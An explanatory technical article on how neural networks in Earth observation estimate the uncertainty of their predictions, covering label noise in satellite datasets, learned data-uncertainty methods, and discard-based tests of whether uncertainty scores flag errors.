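# Using predicted uncertainty to separate reliable from unreliable predictions in Earth observation

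## Satellite predictions, noisy labels and the two kinds of uncertainty

Earth observation (EO) is the measurement of the Earth's surface and atmosphere from satellites and aircraft, and the products that people make from those measurements. Deep neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples, now produce many of these products, including maps of floods and landslides, alerts about volcanic unrest, forecasts of wildfire danger and estimates of forest height. Most of these networks return only an answer, but some also attach an uncertainty score, a number that should be high where the answer is likely to be wrong. A good score would let an emergency service act on answers with low uncertainty at once and pass the others to a person. How well that works depends on where the errors come from, and many come from the images and labels used for training.

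### What satellites record and what networks return

The optical instruments on the European Sentinel-2 and American Landsat satellites measure visible and infrared light coming up from the ground, but they cannot do this through cloud or in darkness. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out a pulse of energy and records how much comes back. Its wavelengths, from about a centimetre to a metre, pass through cloud and, at the longer end, through much of the forest canopy, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*. Still water reflects the pulse away from the satellite and often looks black, as SERC's *How does InSAR work* shows, so analysts can map a flood while the storm is still overhead. Near buildings, the pulse bounces off both ground and wall and returns strongly, so a flooded street may not look dark.

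Interferometric SAR (InSAR) compares two radar images of the same place taken on different dates. Each image records the strength of the echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. If the ground moves towards or away from the satellite between the two dates, the phase changes, and the difference gives a map of ground movement accurate to about a centimetre (US Geological Survey, *InSAR*). The map shows movement as coloured bands, called fringes. Each fringe represents a change in distance of half a radar wavelength (Physics Today, *InSAR, a tool for measuring Earth's surface deformation*), which is 2.8 cm in NASA's example from the Alaskan volcano Okmok. Rings of fringes around a summit suggest that the volcano is swelling or sinking.

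A network's output from such data depends on the task. In classification, it assigns one or more labels to a whole image, such as "ground deformation" or "pasture, river". In segmentation, it labels every pixel to produce a map. In forecasting, it estimates something that has not happened yet, such as whether a fire will break out in a given square kilometre tomorrow. In regression, it estimates a quantity, such as the height of a building or canopy, or the tonnes of wood in a patch of forest.

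### Where to send the rescue team

On 26 August 2026 a glacier collapse on Langtang Lirung, a mountain in Nepal, sent water, ice and debris nearly 100 km downstream. Five days later thousands of people were still missing, much of the area was cut off, and rescuers were relying on satellite images for places they could not reach (ESA, *Nepal flash flood imaged by satellites*, 2026). Neural networks can greatly speed up the analysis of such images. After the magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, Nava and colleagues (2024) used them to find 7,090 landslides within about three hours of receiving the images.

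Suppose such a map shows a slide across the road to one village and nothing at a second village, and only one helicopter is available. If the map is wrong but carries a warning at the second village, rescuers can check with a phone call or a drone flight. Without the warning, the helicopter goes to the wrong place. Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing*, describe such a case, in which a rescue team goes to the wrong site after an earthquake and lives are lost. They add that networks give users little indication when they fail.

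Average accuracy doesn't help the person choosing between the villages. The Taiwanese landslides covered a little over 75 km² of a study area of about 3,300 km², so a map showing no landslides would be right for nearly 98% of the area. Even for a good network, an average describes the whole test set, not the pixel in question. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, make the same point about regression, where the usual summary is the root-mean-square error.

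### Softmax, overconfidence and calibration

Classification networks do already produce something that looks like a per-prediction measure of trust. The last layer gives each class $c$ a raw score $u_c$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits of all $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(u_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(u_k)}$$

If a network gives a pixel a logit of 3 for "flooded" and 1 for "dry", softmax gives "flooded" a probability of 0.88. Doubling both logits raises that probability to 0.98, although the pixel and the predicted class stay the same. Softmax outputs always have the form of probabilities, but they don't necessarily match how often the network is right, a point made in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025).

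Networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that the probabilities they assign to their predictions are higher than their accuracy. Training pushes a network to assign a probability close to 1 to the training label, and that probability can keep rising long after the network classifies the training images correctly, without a matching gain in accuracy on new images. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) traces the finding that networks are overconfident to studies from 2017 and 2019. According to *Capturing expert uncertainty*, a study of seismic signals from volcanoes, labels that allow only one class per example make overconfidence worse where the classes shade into each other.

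Overconfident networks are not calibrated. A network is calibrated if a share $p$ of the predictions to which it gives probability $p$ are correct. Out of 1,000 pixels with a 0.9 probability of flooding, about 900 should be under water. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, checked for calibration in 137 studies that apply such models to floods, fires, droughts and other hazards. Sixteen reported any method related to uncertainty, and two of those reported explicitly calibrated probabilities. Farajpoor and Narimani also warn that calibration can get worse when conditions differ from those in training, and that one overall calibration figure can hide poor performance on rare, serious events.

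A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate good predictions from bad ones. A network that gave every pixel in the Taiwanese study area a 2.3% chance of landslide would be close to calibrated there but useless for finding a landslide. Uncalibrated scores may still rank pixels correctly by how doubtful they are. *Fusing Multi- and Hyperspectral Satellite Data for Harmful Algal Bloom Monitoring* (2025), for example, presents the uncalibrated scores on its bloom maps only as relative measures of confidence. A correct ranking is enough to pick out the worst tenth of a map for review, but acting whenever the chance of flooding passes 30% requires that probability to be accurate.

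### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A network's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric (data) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the inputs and labels, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic (model) uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it.

Forest height is an example of data uncertainty. Above a certain height the satellite signal saturates, meaning it stops changing as the trees get taller, so a 30-metre stand and a 40-metre stand can look alike. Yadav and colleagues list other causes, including atmospheric interference and mixed pixels, where one pixel covers, say, both river and bank. As an example of model uncertainty, Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a network trained on European cities, where skyscrapers are rare, and then used on Asian ones. The images may be sharp,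 but the network was not trained on any like them. They call this mismatch between training and use distributional uncertainty and treat it as a special case of model uncertainty.

Gou, Salberg and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning*, write the split as a sum. For a new input $x^*$, an unknown true value $y^*$ and network parameters $\theta$,

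$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*|x^*) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y^*|x^*,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y^*|x^*,\theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The left-hand term of the sum is the noise variance that each plausible network predicts, averaged over the networks. The right-hand term is the variance of the networks' best estimates. Suppose five networks are trained separately on the same forest data. If all five estimate a canopy height of 20 m with a standard deviation of 7 m, the total variance is 49 m², all of it aleatoric. If they estimate 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, the total variance is 54 m², of which 50 m² is epistemic. A user who sees only the total would find the two forests about equally uncertain, but new training data from the region would help a lot with the second forest and hardly at all with the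 first.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something extra about each input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A laser height measurement, for example, would distinguish the two saturated forests. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore treats the split as a modelling convention, not a fact about the data, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the inputs and the type of model. Gou and colleagues conclude that decision-makers most need the total uncertainty, which is reasonable advice if the total is available. But many systems estimate only the aleatoric part, and then the split matters a great deal, because a network can predict very little noise for a kind of image absent from its training data.

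### Four ways a label goes wrong

Much of the data uncertainty in EO comes from noisy labels, which are labels that differ from the truth. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, observe that remote sensing researchers have paid little attention to handling such labels automatically. Even a small share of wrong labels can harm a classifier. In *Machine learning detection of small Strombolian eruptions in noisy multitemporal infrared images*, moving 1,288 wrongly labelled pictures, 2.38% of the expanded set, out of the "background" class measurably changed the classifier's performance.

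*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of label noise into four groups and pairs each group with a dataset.

Labelling by volunteers, machine-learning practitioners or automatic methods is cheap but produces more mistakes than labelling by specialists. For example, BigEarthNet, a collection of Sentinel-2 image patches from ten European countries, takes its labels from CORINE Land Cover, a European database that merges national ones. Some countries interpreted the images by eye and others used partly or fully automatic methods. Compared with field surveys, the resulting database is less than 90% reliable.

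**Signals that experts cannot tell apart.** A team of specialists labelled Hephaestus, a worldwide set of InSAR images of volcanoes. Their difficulty was that water vapour delays the radar wave, which produces fringes much like those of moving ground. In Big Island Video News' *VOLCANO WATCH* (2022), Logan Fusso, a geophysicist at the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory, shows an image spanning twelve days with similar rings over both Mauna Loa and Mauna Kea. GPS instruments showed no significant movement on Mauna Kea, so the rings on Mauna Loa were probably caused by weather too. An annotator with the image alone could easily have marked both volcanoes as inflating.

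Some labels are noisy because the event itself is partly random. A Greek wildfire dataset divides the country into one-kilometre squares and labels a square "high danger" if a fire broke out there the next day. But a fire also needs a spark, so a parched hillside where nothing ignites is labelled "low danger". The dataset reduces this problem by taking low-danger examples only from days without a fire anywhere in the region, but Kondylatos and colleagues still regard the noise as a significant concern. The noise also distorts the scoring, because a network that correctly rates that hillside as dangerous is marked wrong.

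Labels can be misaligned with images even when they are made carefully. On the Japanese island of Hokkaido, experts carefully mapped earthquake-triggered landslides in the field, but their outlines don't line up exactly with the SAR images. Pixels just inside an outline may therefore show intact slope, and pixels just outside it may show debris.

Better labels could remove some of this data uncertainty. A new survey would correct the land-cover labels, and better registration would move the Hokkaido outlines into place. But no survey can show whether a fire would have started in a place where there was no spark. Data uncertainty is usually called "irreducible", which here means only that collecting more examples in the same way will not reduce it.

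Label noise is uneven in all four datasets. Land-cover labels are more reliable for rivers and lakes than for sparse vegetation, which blends into its neighbours. A strong, clean ring of fringes is easy to label, but labelling a faint one, early in a period of unrest or where the radar signal has degraded, takes judgement. A "low danger" label is nearly always correct in January but often doubtful in August. Errors in the Hokkaido outlines are mostly at the edges of a landslide. Noise that varies from input to input is heteroscedastic. Here it varies with features of the input, such as the season, the blur of a boundary or the faintness of a fringe, so a network can learn to predict it.

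### From a score to a flag

A prediction is flagged "uncertain" if its uncertainty score $u(x)$ is above a chosen threshold $t$, and "certain" otherwise. Users act on the certain predictions and check the uncertain ones by other means. *Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation* (2026) gives the example of a city district where radar echoes from buildings make the flood depth estimate doubtful, so the response agency sends a drone instead of relying on the estimate.

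Coverage is the share of predictions whose uncertainty is below the threshold $t$. Raising $t$ increases coverage and leaves reviewers fewer correct predictions to check, but more errors pass as certain. If the uncertainty score is low where the network is wrong, no choice of $t$ will reliably separate its mistakes from its correct predictions. Those errors are marked certain and go unreviewed to the people deciding where the helicopter flies.

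## How a network learns to predict its own data uncertainty

A network can produce its own uncertainty score if its last layer has two kinds of output, one for the answer and one for how far off the answer is likely to be. The second kind is hard to train because a land-cover dataset has a label for every image, but nobody can label an image with its true uncertainty. In the 1990s, researchers worked out how to train both outputs on the ordinary labels for regression. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied that method to images and extended it to classification.

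### Learning the spread from ordinary labels

Suppose a network estimates canopy height and returns two numbers for each pixel, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Training treats the height in the label, $y$, as a draw from a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, that means minimising the average over all training pixels of

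$$\ell = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma(x)^2} + \log \sigma(x)$$

A larger $\sigma$ shrinks the fraction, which reduces the effect of an error on the loss, but it also increases the logarithm on every pixel, including those where the mean is right. If a label is 10 m away from the mean, the loss is about 50 for a $\sigma$ of 1 m, 2.8 for 10 m and 4.6 for 100 m. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error.

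The network cannot predict the error on a single pixel, so the best it can do is match $\sigma^2$ to the average squared error over pixels that it cannot tell apart. If half the stands with a saturated signal are 30 m tall and half are 40 m, the loss is lowest for a mean of 35 m and a $\sigma$ of 5 m. The network therefore learns $\sigma$ from the scatter of the labels around its estimate.

Kendall and Gal call the effect on training "loss attenuation". An error on a pixel with a $\sigma$ of 10 m counts a hundredth as much as the same error on a pixel with a $\sigma$ of 1 m, so wrong labels in noisy places affect the network less. When labels are few, however, the same mechanism can let training lower the loss by inflating $\sigma$ instead of improving the mean. *CAAL* (2026), which deals with atmospheric data that are expensive to label, separates the two objectives for that reason. A network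 that memorises its training labels makes hardly any errors on them, so $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero and the network is overconfident on new images.

### Noise on the logits

Class labels have no such scatter to measure, because there is no numerical distance between "pasture" and "arable land". Kendall and Gal therefore put the noise one step earlier, on the logits. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) gave this method a firmer justification and added one setting in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*. Kondylatos and colleagues applied the resulting method to satellite data.

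The justification starts from a model of how labels arise, which Collier and colleagues take from econometrics. Each class has a hidden score for the image, with a fixed part and a random part, and the label is the class with the highest score. An annotator looking at mixed farmland may lean towards "pasture" but choose "arable land" if the random parts give it the higher score. If the random parts are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, the probability that a class has the highest score is its softmax probability. Anyone who trains an ordinary classifier therefore assumes, usually without noticing, that the labels of all images and classes are equally noisy. This assumption fails for land cover, landslides, volcanoes and wildfires.

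Collier and colleagues drop it by letting the noise vary. For each class $c$, the last layer returns a mean logit $f_c(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c(x)$, and the hidden score follows a normal distribution:

$$u_c(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_c(x),\,\sigma_c(x)^2\big)$$

No simple formula gives the probability that class $c$ wins under this noise, so the computer simulates it, a technique known as Monte Carlo sampling. For each draw $s$ it takes one random number $\epsilon_c^s$ per class from a standard normal distribution, adds the noise to the logits and passes the result through the softmax function:

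$$p_c^s = \frac{\exp\big((f_c(x)+\sigma_c(x)\,\epsilon_c^s)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big((f_k(x)+\sigma_k(x)\,\epsilon_k^s)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a positive number, the temperature, which Kendall and Gal's version implicitly fixes at 1. After $S$ draws, the mean is the prediction and the variance is the uncertainty score:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c^s, \qquad v_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(p_c^s-\bar p_c\big)^2$$

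Kondylatos and colleagues take 1,000 draws during both training and prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) computes data uncertainty with the same formulas.

### Two pixels with the same mean gap

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters, so a single noise term is enough. For example, one pixel on a landslide map lies in the middle of a slide and another lies at its edge. For both, the mean logit is 2 higher for "landslide" than for "intact slope", and the temperature is 1. The noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the middle pixel and 3 for the edge pixel. Three draws of −1, 0 and +1 can stand in for the thousand draws. They give gaps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for the middle pixel and −1, 2 and 5 for the edge pixel.

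| Probability of "landslide" | Draw −1 | Draw 0 | Draw +1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pixel (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.002 |
| Edge pixel (standard deviation 3) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The edge pixel's variance is about fifty times the middle pixel's, so any threshold between the two flags the edge pixel and passes the middle one. Noise also lowers the edge pixel's mean probability from 0.88 to 0.71. Softmax flattens out near 1, so a draw in favour of "landslide" adds only 0.11, while a draw against it subtracts 0.61.

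The network learns these spreads by minimising a loss, which for each pixel is the negative logarithm of the mean probability of its label. Suppose the outlines are slightly out of place, so that of ten edge pixels that look alike, seven are labelled "landslide" and three "intact slope". Their average loss is 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.61 with a standard deviation of 3, so training increases the noise there. In the middle of the landslide, where all ten labels are "landslide", the loss is 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.34 with 3, so training reduces the noise.

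Class labels do not determine the variance the way heights do in regression. A network could also give the edge pixel a mean gap of 0.92 and no noise, which would make the variance zero. Its probability for "landslide" would again be 0.71, and the loss would be the same because it depends only on the mean probability. Kendall and Gal hint at this when they call these classifiers "peculiar models", because any classifier already has uncertainty that varies with the input. Which solution a network reaches depends on its architecture and on how training goes.

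In practice, the predicted variance is often high where one would expect the data to be noisy. Collier and colleagues mapped it for everyday photographs and found the highest values along object edges, where annotators are least exact because they outline groups of pixels at a time. But the mathematics does not guarantee this, so a learned variance needs testing against real errors before anyone relies on it.

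### What the temperature trades off

The hidden-score model depends on how often each class wins. Counting wins would simulate this faithfully, but a network cannot learn from a count because a small change in the logits usually changes no winner. The training algorithm therefore gets no signal about which way to adjust the logits. The tempered softmax replaces each win or loss with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the logits.

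At a low temperature, nearly every draw gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the approximation is close to the true count, but the training signal varies greatly from one set of draws to the next. A high temperature steadies the signal but moves the approximation further from the model. This is a bias-variance trade-off, where "variance" means noise in the training signal, not the uncertainty score.

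The best temperature varies widely from task to task. Collier and colleagues found optimal temperatures of 0.05 for one set of photographs and 10 for a set of house numbers with artificially corrupted labels. On ImageNet-21k, which has more than 12 million photographs in 21,843 classes, the model with a temperature of 1 and an ordinary classifier were both 45.9% accurate. Lowering the model's temperature to 0.15 raised its accuracy to 46.8%. Tuning the temperature of the ordinary classifier raised its accuracy to 46.3%, so roughly half of the small gain came from tuning alone.

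Kondylatos and colleagues tried nineteen temperatures between 0.1 and 10 for each task and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The best temperature was 1 for land cover, 2 for landslides and 0.2 for wildfire danger. For volcanoes it was 0.9, 1 or 5, depending on which of three networks they trained on the same images. A temperature that works well for one EO task or network therefore can't be assumed to suit another.

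This temperature differs from temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence that divides a trained network's logits by a constant. Temperature scaling cannot change which class has the highest probability, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. Collier and colleagues apply their temperature during training, where it changes what the network learns. They got their best calibration by using both.

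The temperature also changes the scale of the uncertainty score. For the edge pixel above, the same three draws give a variance of 0.22 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.013 at a temperature of 5. Training would adjust the logits to some extent, but the same variance can still indicate different levels of uncertainty in networks with different temperatures, so a threshold chosen for one may flag far too many or too few pixels in another.

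### Cheap to compute, but trained on familiar images

Predicting data uncertainty adds little computation because the network processes each image only once. Most of the computation is in the layers that turn the image into a compact description, and the random draws happen afterwards, in the last step. A two-class image classifier with 1,000 draws needs only 2,000 random numbers per image. In Kendall and Gal's tests, a network took 150 milliseconds per image, and data uncertainty added a negligible amount of time. They estimated model uncertainty by running the network 50 times with random parts of it switched off, which often made it 50 times slower. At that speed, a map of a whole country after an earthquake could include data uncertainty everywhere but model uncertainty for only a few chosen tiles.

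The formulas also assume that the noise in each class is independent of the noise in the others. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) removes this assumption, which would matter where two classes, such as pasture and arable land, are easy to confuse. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) tests a version whose noise is correlated between pixels.

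A more serious limitation is that the network learns to predict the variance from its training images. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate depth in outdoor photographs and then tested it on indoor ones. Its average data uncertainty fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, while its model uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They conclude that data uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images. Their segmentation results are less clear-cut. When they tested a network trained on street scenes on indoor scenes, its data uncertainty, measured there by entropy, more than doubled. But its model uncertainty rose almost ninefold, so data uncertainty was at best a weak sign that the images were unfamiliar.

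### One minus the highest probability

Before paying for any of this, a user might ask what the ordinary softmax output can do. The simplest score for a prediction is

$$1-\max_c\, p_c$$

The uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the most probable class, so a probability of 0.88 gives a score of 0.12. The score needs no extra outputs, draws or retraining. Rey and colleagues use it for each pixel of a land-cover map. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls the rule that thresholds the highest probability "softmax response" and traces it to work from 2016 and 2017.

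Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well the highest class probability separates correct from wrong predictions on three standard image datasets. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time for handwritten digits, and 93% and 87% of the time for two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Guessing would give 50%. The wrong predictions had average probabilities of 86%, 80% and 66%, so the values were misleading as probabilities even though they ranked predictions well.

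If a network's predicted probabilities were exactly right for every image, one minus the highest probability would be the chance that the prediction is wrong, and no other score could rank errors better. A learned variance can therefore improve on this score only where the probabilities are inaccurate.

In the edge pixel example, adding noise lowered the mean probability from 0.88 to 0.71, so the simple score, computed on the mean, rose from 0.12 to 0.29. The simple score therefore already reflects much of what the network learned about noise, which may leave little room to improve on it. A pixel with a mean gap of 0.92 and no noise has the same simple score of 0.29, but its variance is zero, compared with 0.10 for the edge pixel. If 0.71 is the right probability for both, each prediction has a 29% chance of being wrong, even though zero variance implies that the noise-free one is certain.

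At low temperatures, the two scores rank predictions in nearly the same order when there are two classes. Every draw is then close to 0 or 1, so the variance is close to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which gives the same order as one minus the highest probability. This may explain why Kondylatos and colleagues found high uncertainty for intermediate fire probabilities and low uncertainty for those near 0 and 1 on their wildfire maps, where the best temperature was 0.2. They suggest that softmax probabilities might be a reasonable proxy for data uncertainty in that task, but leave the comparison to later work.

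The simple score also does well in similar comparisons elsewhere. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, by withholding each one's least certain answers. They found a single ordinary network "highly competitive", though some more elaborate methods beat it and others did worse. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) studies networks with an extra output trained to decide when to withhold an answer. These networks did better when the highest softmax probability was used for that decision instead. On unfamiliar images, however, Hofman and colleagues found the simple score clearly behind methods such as ensembles, which combine several networks. Kendall and Gal's results suggest that a learned variance would not help much there.

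A learned variance may still be useful. Training with variable noise reduces the influence of bad labels, which can improve the probabilities and therefore the simple score. If the probabilities remain overconfident, the variance may also carry information that they lack. It is therefore worth testing against the simple score on the same network, but it needs to perform better to justify its use, since the simple score requires no extra output.

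### Heights and biomass

Regression has no softmax probability to use as an uncertainty estimate. If a network predicts only a height of 22 m, the reader can't tell whether the error could be 1 m or 10 m, so the uncertainty has to come from an added output or another method. Yadav and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it by giving the same network two different heads, the final layers that turn its internal features into numbers. The network takes a year of monthly Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images and makes maps with 10 m pixels. The building data come from the Netherlands, Estonia, Switzerland and Germany and the forest data from Finland, with labels mostly from airborne laser surveys.

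The Gaussian head predicts a mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation for each pixel, and is trained with the loss given earlier. Yadav and colleagues add terms to this loss that give more weight to pixels containing buildings or trees and keep edges sharp. The predicted distribution is symmetric, so a mean of 20 m with a standard deviation of 4 m makes 16 m and 24 m equally likely.

The quantile head makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It returns estimates of the 10th, 50th and 90th quantiles, meaning the heights below which the true value should fall 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. For a quantile $q$, a label $y$ and an estimate $\hat Q_q$, the loss is

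$$\rho_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat Q_q) & \text{if } y \ge \hat Q_q\\ (1-q)\,(\hat Q_q-y) & \text{if } y < \hat Q_q\end{cases}$$

For the 90th quantile and a building 20 m tall, the loss is 4.5 if the network estimates 15 m but only 0.5 if it estimates 25 m. Because underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, training pushes the estimate up until about nine in ten labels lie below it. Extra loss terms keep the three quantiles in order, push the share of labels between the outer two towards 80%, and narrow that interval where the middle estimate is accurate. The interval can be lopsided, and for buildings and biomass its upper part is usually wider, which fits the tendency of both heads to underestimate high values.

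For both heads, interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted interval (a different quantity from the share of predictions that a user keeps). Yadav and colleagues report these results for the test sets:

| Task | Error, Gaussian head | Error, quantile head | Within 1 standard deviation (expected 68%) | Within 2 standard deviations (expected 95%) | Between 10th and 90th quantile (expected 80%) |
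|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 2.56 m | 2.37 m | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Canopy height | 2.33 m | 2.54 m | 82% | 94% | 79% |
| Biomass per pixel | 30.1 t | 32.7 t | 75% | 96% | 82% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors. Predicting uncertainty reduces accuracy only slightly. A similar network without it had an error of 2.35 m on buildings, and the best earlier model on the biomass data had an error of 31.1 tonnes. For canopy height, both heads had less than half the error of two existing global maps, but that comparison favors the heads, since Yadav and colleagues trained and tested them on Finnish forests.

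For the quantile head, Yadav and colleagues counted a label as inside the interval if it missed by less than 1 m, or by less than 10 tonnes for biomass, so strict coverage is lower than the table shows. The 1 m tolerance on each side is large compared with the typical error of about 2.5 m. In the Gaussian head's canopy results, far more errors than expected fall within one standard deviation, but slightly fewer than expected fall within two. The predicted spread is therefore too wide for ordinary errors and too narrow for large ones, and multiplying it by a constant would fix one problem and worsen the other.

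The large errors are mostly in tall buildings and heavy forest. Above about 37 m of canopy or 500 tonnes of biomass, both heads underestimate strongly, and their intervals widen but still miss many of the true values. This is a failure for anyone who needs a guaranteed range, but it is less serious for flagging, because a wide interval is enough to send the pixel to a reviewer. Because the intervals are wider for tall objects, a fixed threshold in metres will mostly flag those, and a small house with a badly wrong height may pass as certain.

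### Flagging bad cloud removal

One of the earlier uses of predicted variance to flag unreliable predictions in EO was in cloud removal, where a network fills in the ground that clouds hide from an optical satellite. The filled-in ground can look as real as the rest of the image, so errors can be hard to spot. For *UnCRtainTS* (2023), Ebel, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues trained a network to combine three cloudy Sentinel-2 images with radar images of the same place. For each pixel, it predicts the 13 channels of a clear image and a separate variance for each channel. A version with one variance shared by all channels had about three times the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual error.

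Predicting the variance raised the root-mean-square error slightly, from 0.049 to 0.051, although other measures of image quality improved. Ebel and colleagues attribute the increase to the trade-off in the Gaussian loss between fitting the mean and fitting the variance. The variance was high under persistent cloud and cloud shadow, and where the surface changed between images, as with breaking waves and ripening crops. When they dropped the half of the reconstructed test images with the highest predicted variance, the squared error of the remaining images was almost half that of the full set.

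## How uncertainty flags are tested against errors

There is no gold standard for uncertainty, as Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*. A forester can check a height map against a laser survey, but no instrument measures how uncertain a prediction should have been. Researchers therefore test a weaker requirement, that predictions with low uncertainty should be accurate and inaccurate predictions should have high uncertainty. They take labeled test images, mark each prediction right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones have higher uncertainty scores. Several standard tests do this, but a score can do well on any one of them and still be poor at flagging unreliable predictions.

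### Discarding the most uncertain predictions

The discard test removes predictions in steps, most uncertain first, and recomputes the error on the rest each time. Suppose a network labels ten hillsides as "landslide" or "intact" and gets three wrong. When all ten are ranked from most to least uncertain, the wrong labels are at ranks 1, 2 and 5.

| Predictions discarded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 9 |
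|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the rest | 3 of 10 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 6 | none |
| Error rate | 30% | 22.2% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The error falls from 30% to 12.5% after two discards and to zero after five. It rises in between because the predictions at ranks 3 and 4 are correct, and removing them leaves the last error in a smaller group. Random discarding would, on average, leave the error at 30%.

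Two numbers usually summarise the curve. If it has $N$ points and $\epsilon_i$ is the error at point $i$, they are

$$\mathrm{MF}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\mathbb{1}[\epsilon_i\ge\epsilon_{i+1}],\qquad \mathrm{DI}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_{i+1})$$

The monotonicity fraction (MF) is the share of steps at which the error does not rise. The discard improvement (DI) is the mean drop in error per step. (Both Kondylatos and colleagues and *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* print an indicator function around the difference in the DI formula, apparently by mistake.)

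The ten hillsides give ten points and nine steps. The error does not rise at seven of the nine steps, so the MF is 0.78, and the DI is 30/9, or 3.3 percentage points. At four of those seven steps the error stays at zero, which the formula counts as a success. The MF also depends on the step size. If the test discarded half the hillsides at once, the only step would go from 30% to 0% and the MF would be 1.

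The DI depends only on the first and last errors, because all the others cancel in the sum, leaving $(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_N)/(N-1)$. An error curve that stays at 30% for eight steps and drops to zero at the ninth therefore also has a DI of 3.3 points, although its flags would help only users willing to discard nine tenths of the map.

### When a falling curve means little

Suppose 1,000 predictions are sorted by uncertainty into ten groups of 100. The most uncertain group contains 20 errors, the next 19, and so on down to 11 in the least uncertain. Discarding the groups one by one, starting with the most uncertain, lowers the error rate from 15.5% to 15%, then 14.5%, and eventually 11%. The error rate falls at every step, so the MF is 1, the maximum. But if the order within each group is random, a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction only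 56% of the time, compared with 50% if uncertainty were assigned at random.

An MF of 1 means only that each discarded batch had an average error at least as high as that of the predictions that remained. *Center-fixing of tropical cyclones using uncertainty-aware deep learning* (2024), which locates storm centres in satellite images, overstates this by taking an MF of 1 to mean that a model's uncertainty is perfectly correlated with its error.

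The choice of error measure matters too. Kondylatos and colleagues plot the average of the loss used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the label. Suppose a network makes five correct predictions with probabilities of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Their average loss is 0.31. Discarding the least confident prediction each time lowers it to 0.23, 0.17, 0.11 and then 0.05, even though the network made no mistakes. Hesitant predictions have a high loss even when they are right, so an uncertainty score that peaks at middling probabilities, as theirs did on the wildfire maps, will produce a falling loss curve more or less automatically.

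Loss shows confident mistakes more clearly than the error rate does. A wrong prediction made with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, nearly eight times that of a correct one made at 0.55. If confident mistakes remain among the predictions that users keep, the loss curve tends to turn upwards at the end, while the error rate may hardly move. Plotting both curves would separate changes in confidence from changes in the error rate. Like loss, the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, penalises correct forecasts made with low confidence. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses it to test forecasts of new thunderstorms, and a correct forecast made at 0.55 scores 0.20, against 0.0025 for one made at 0.95.

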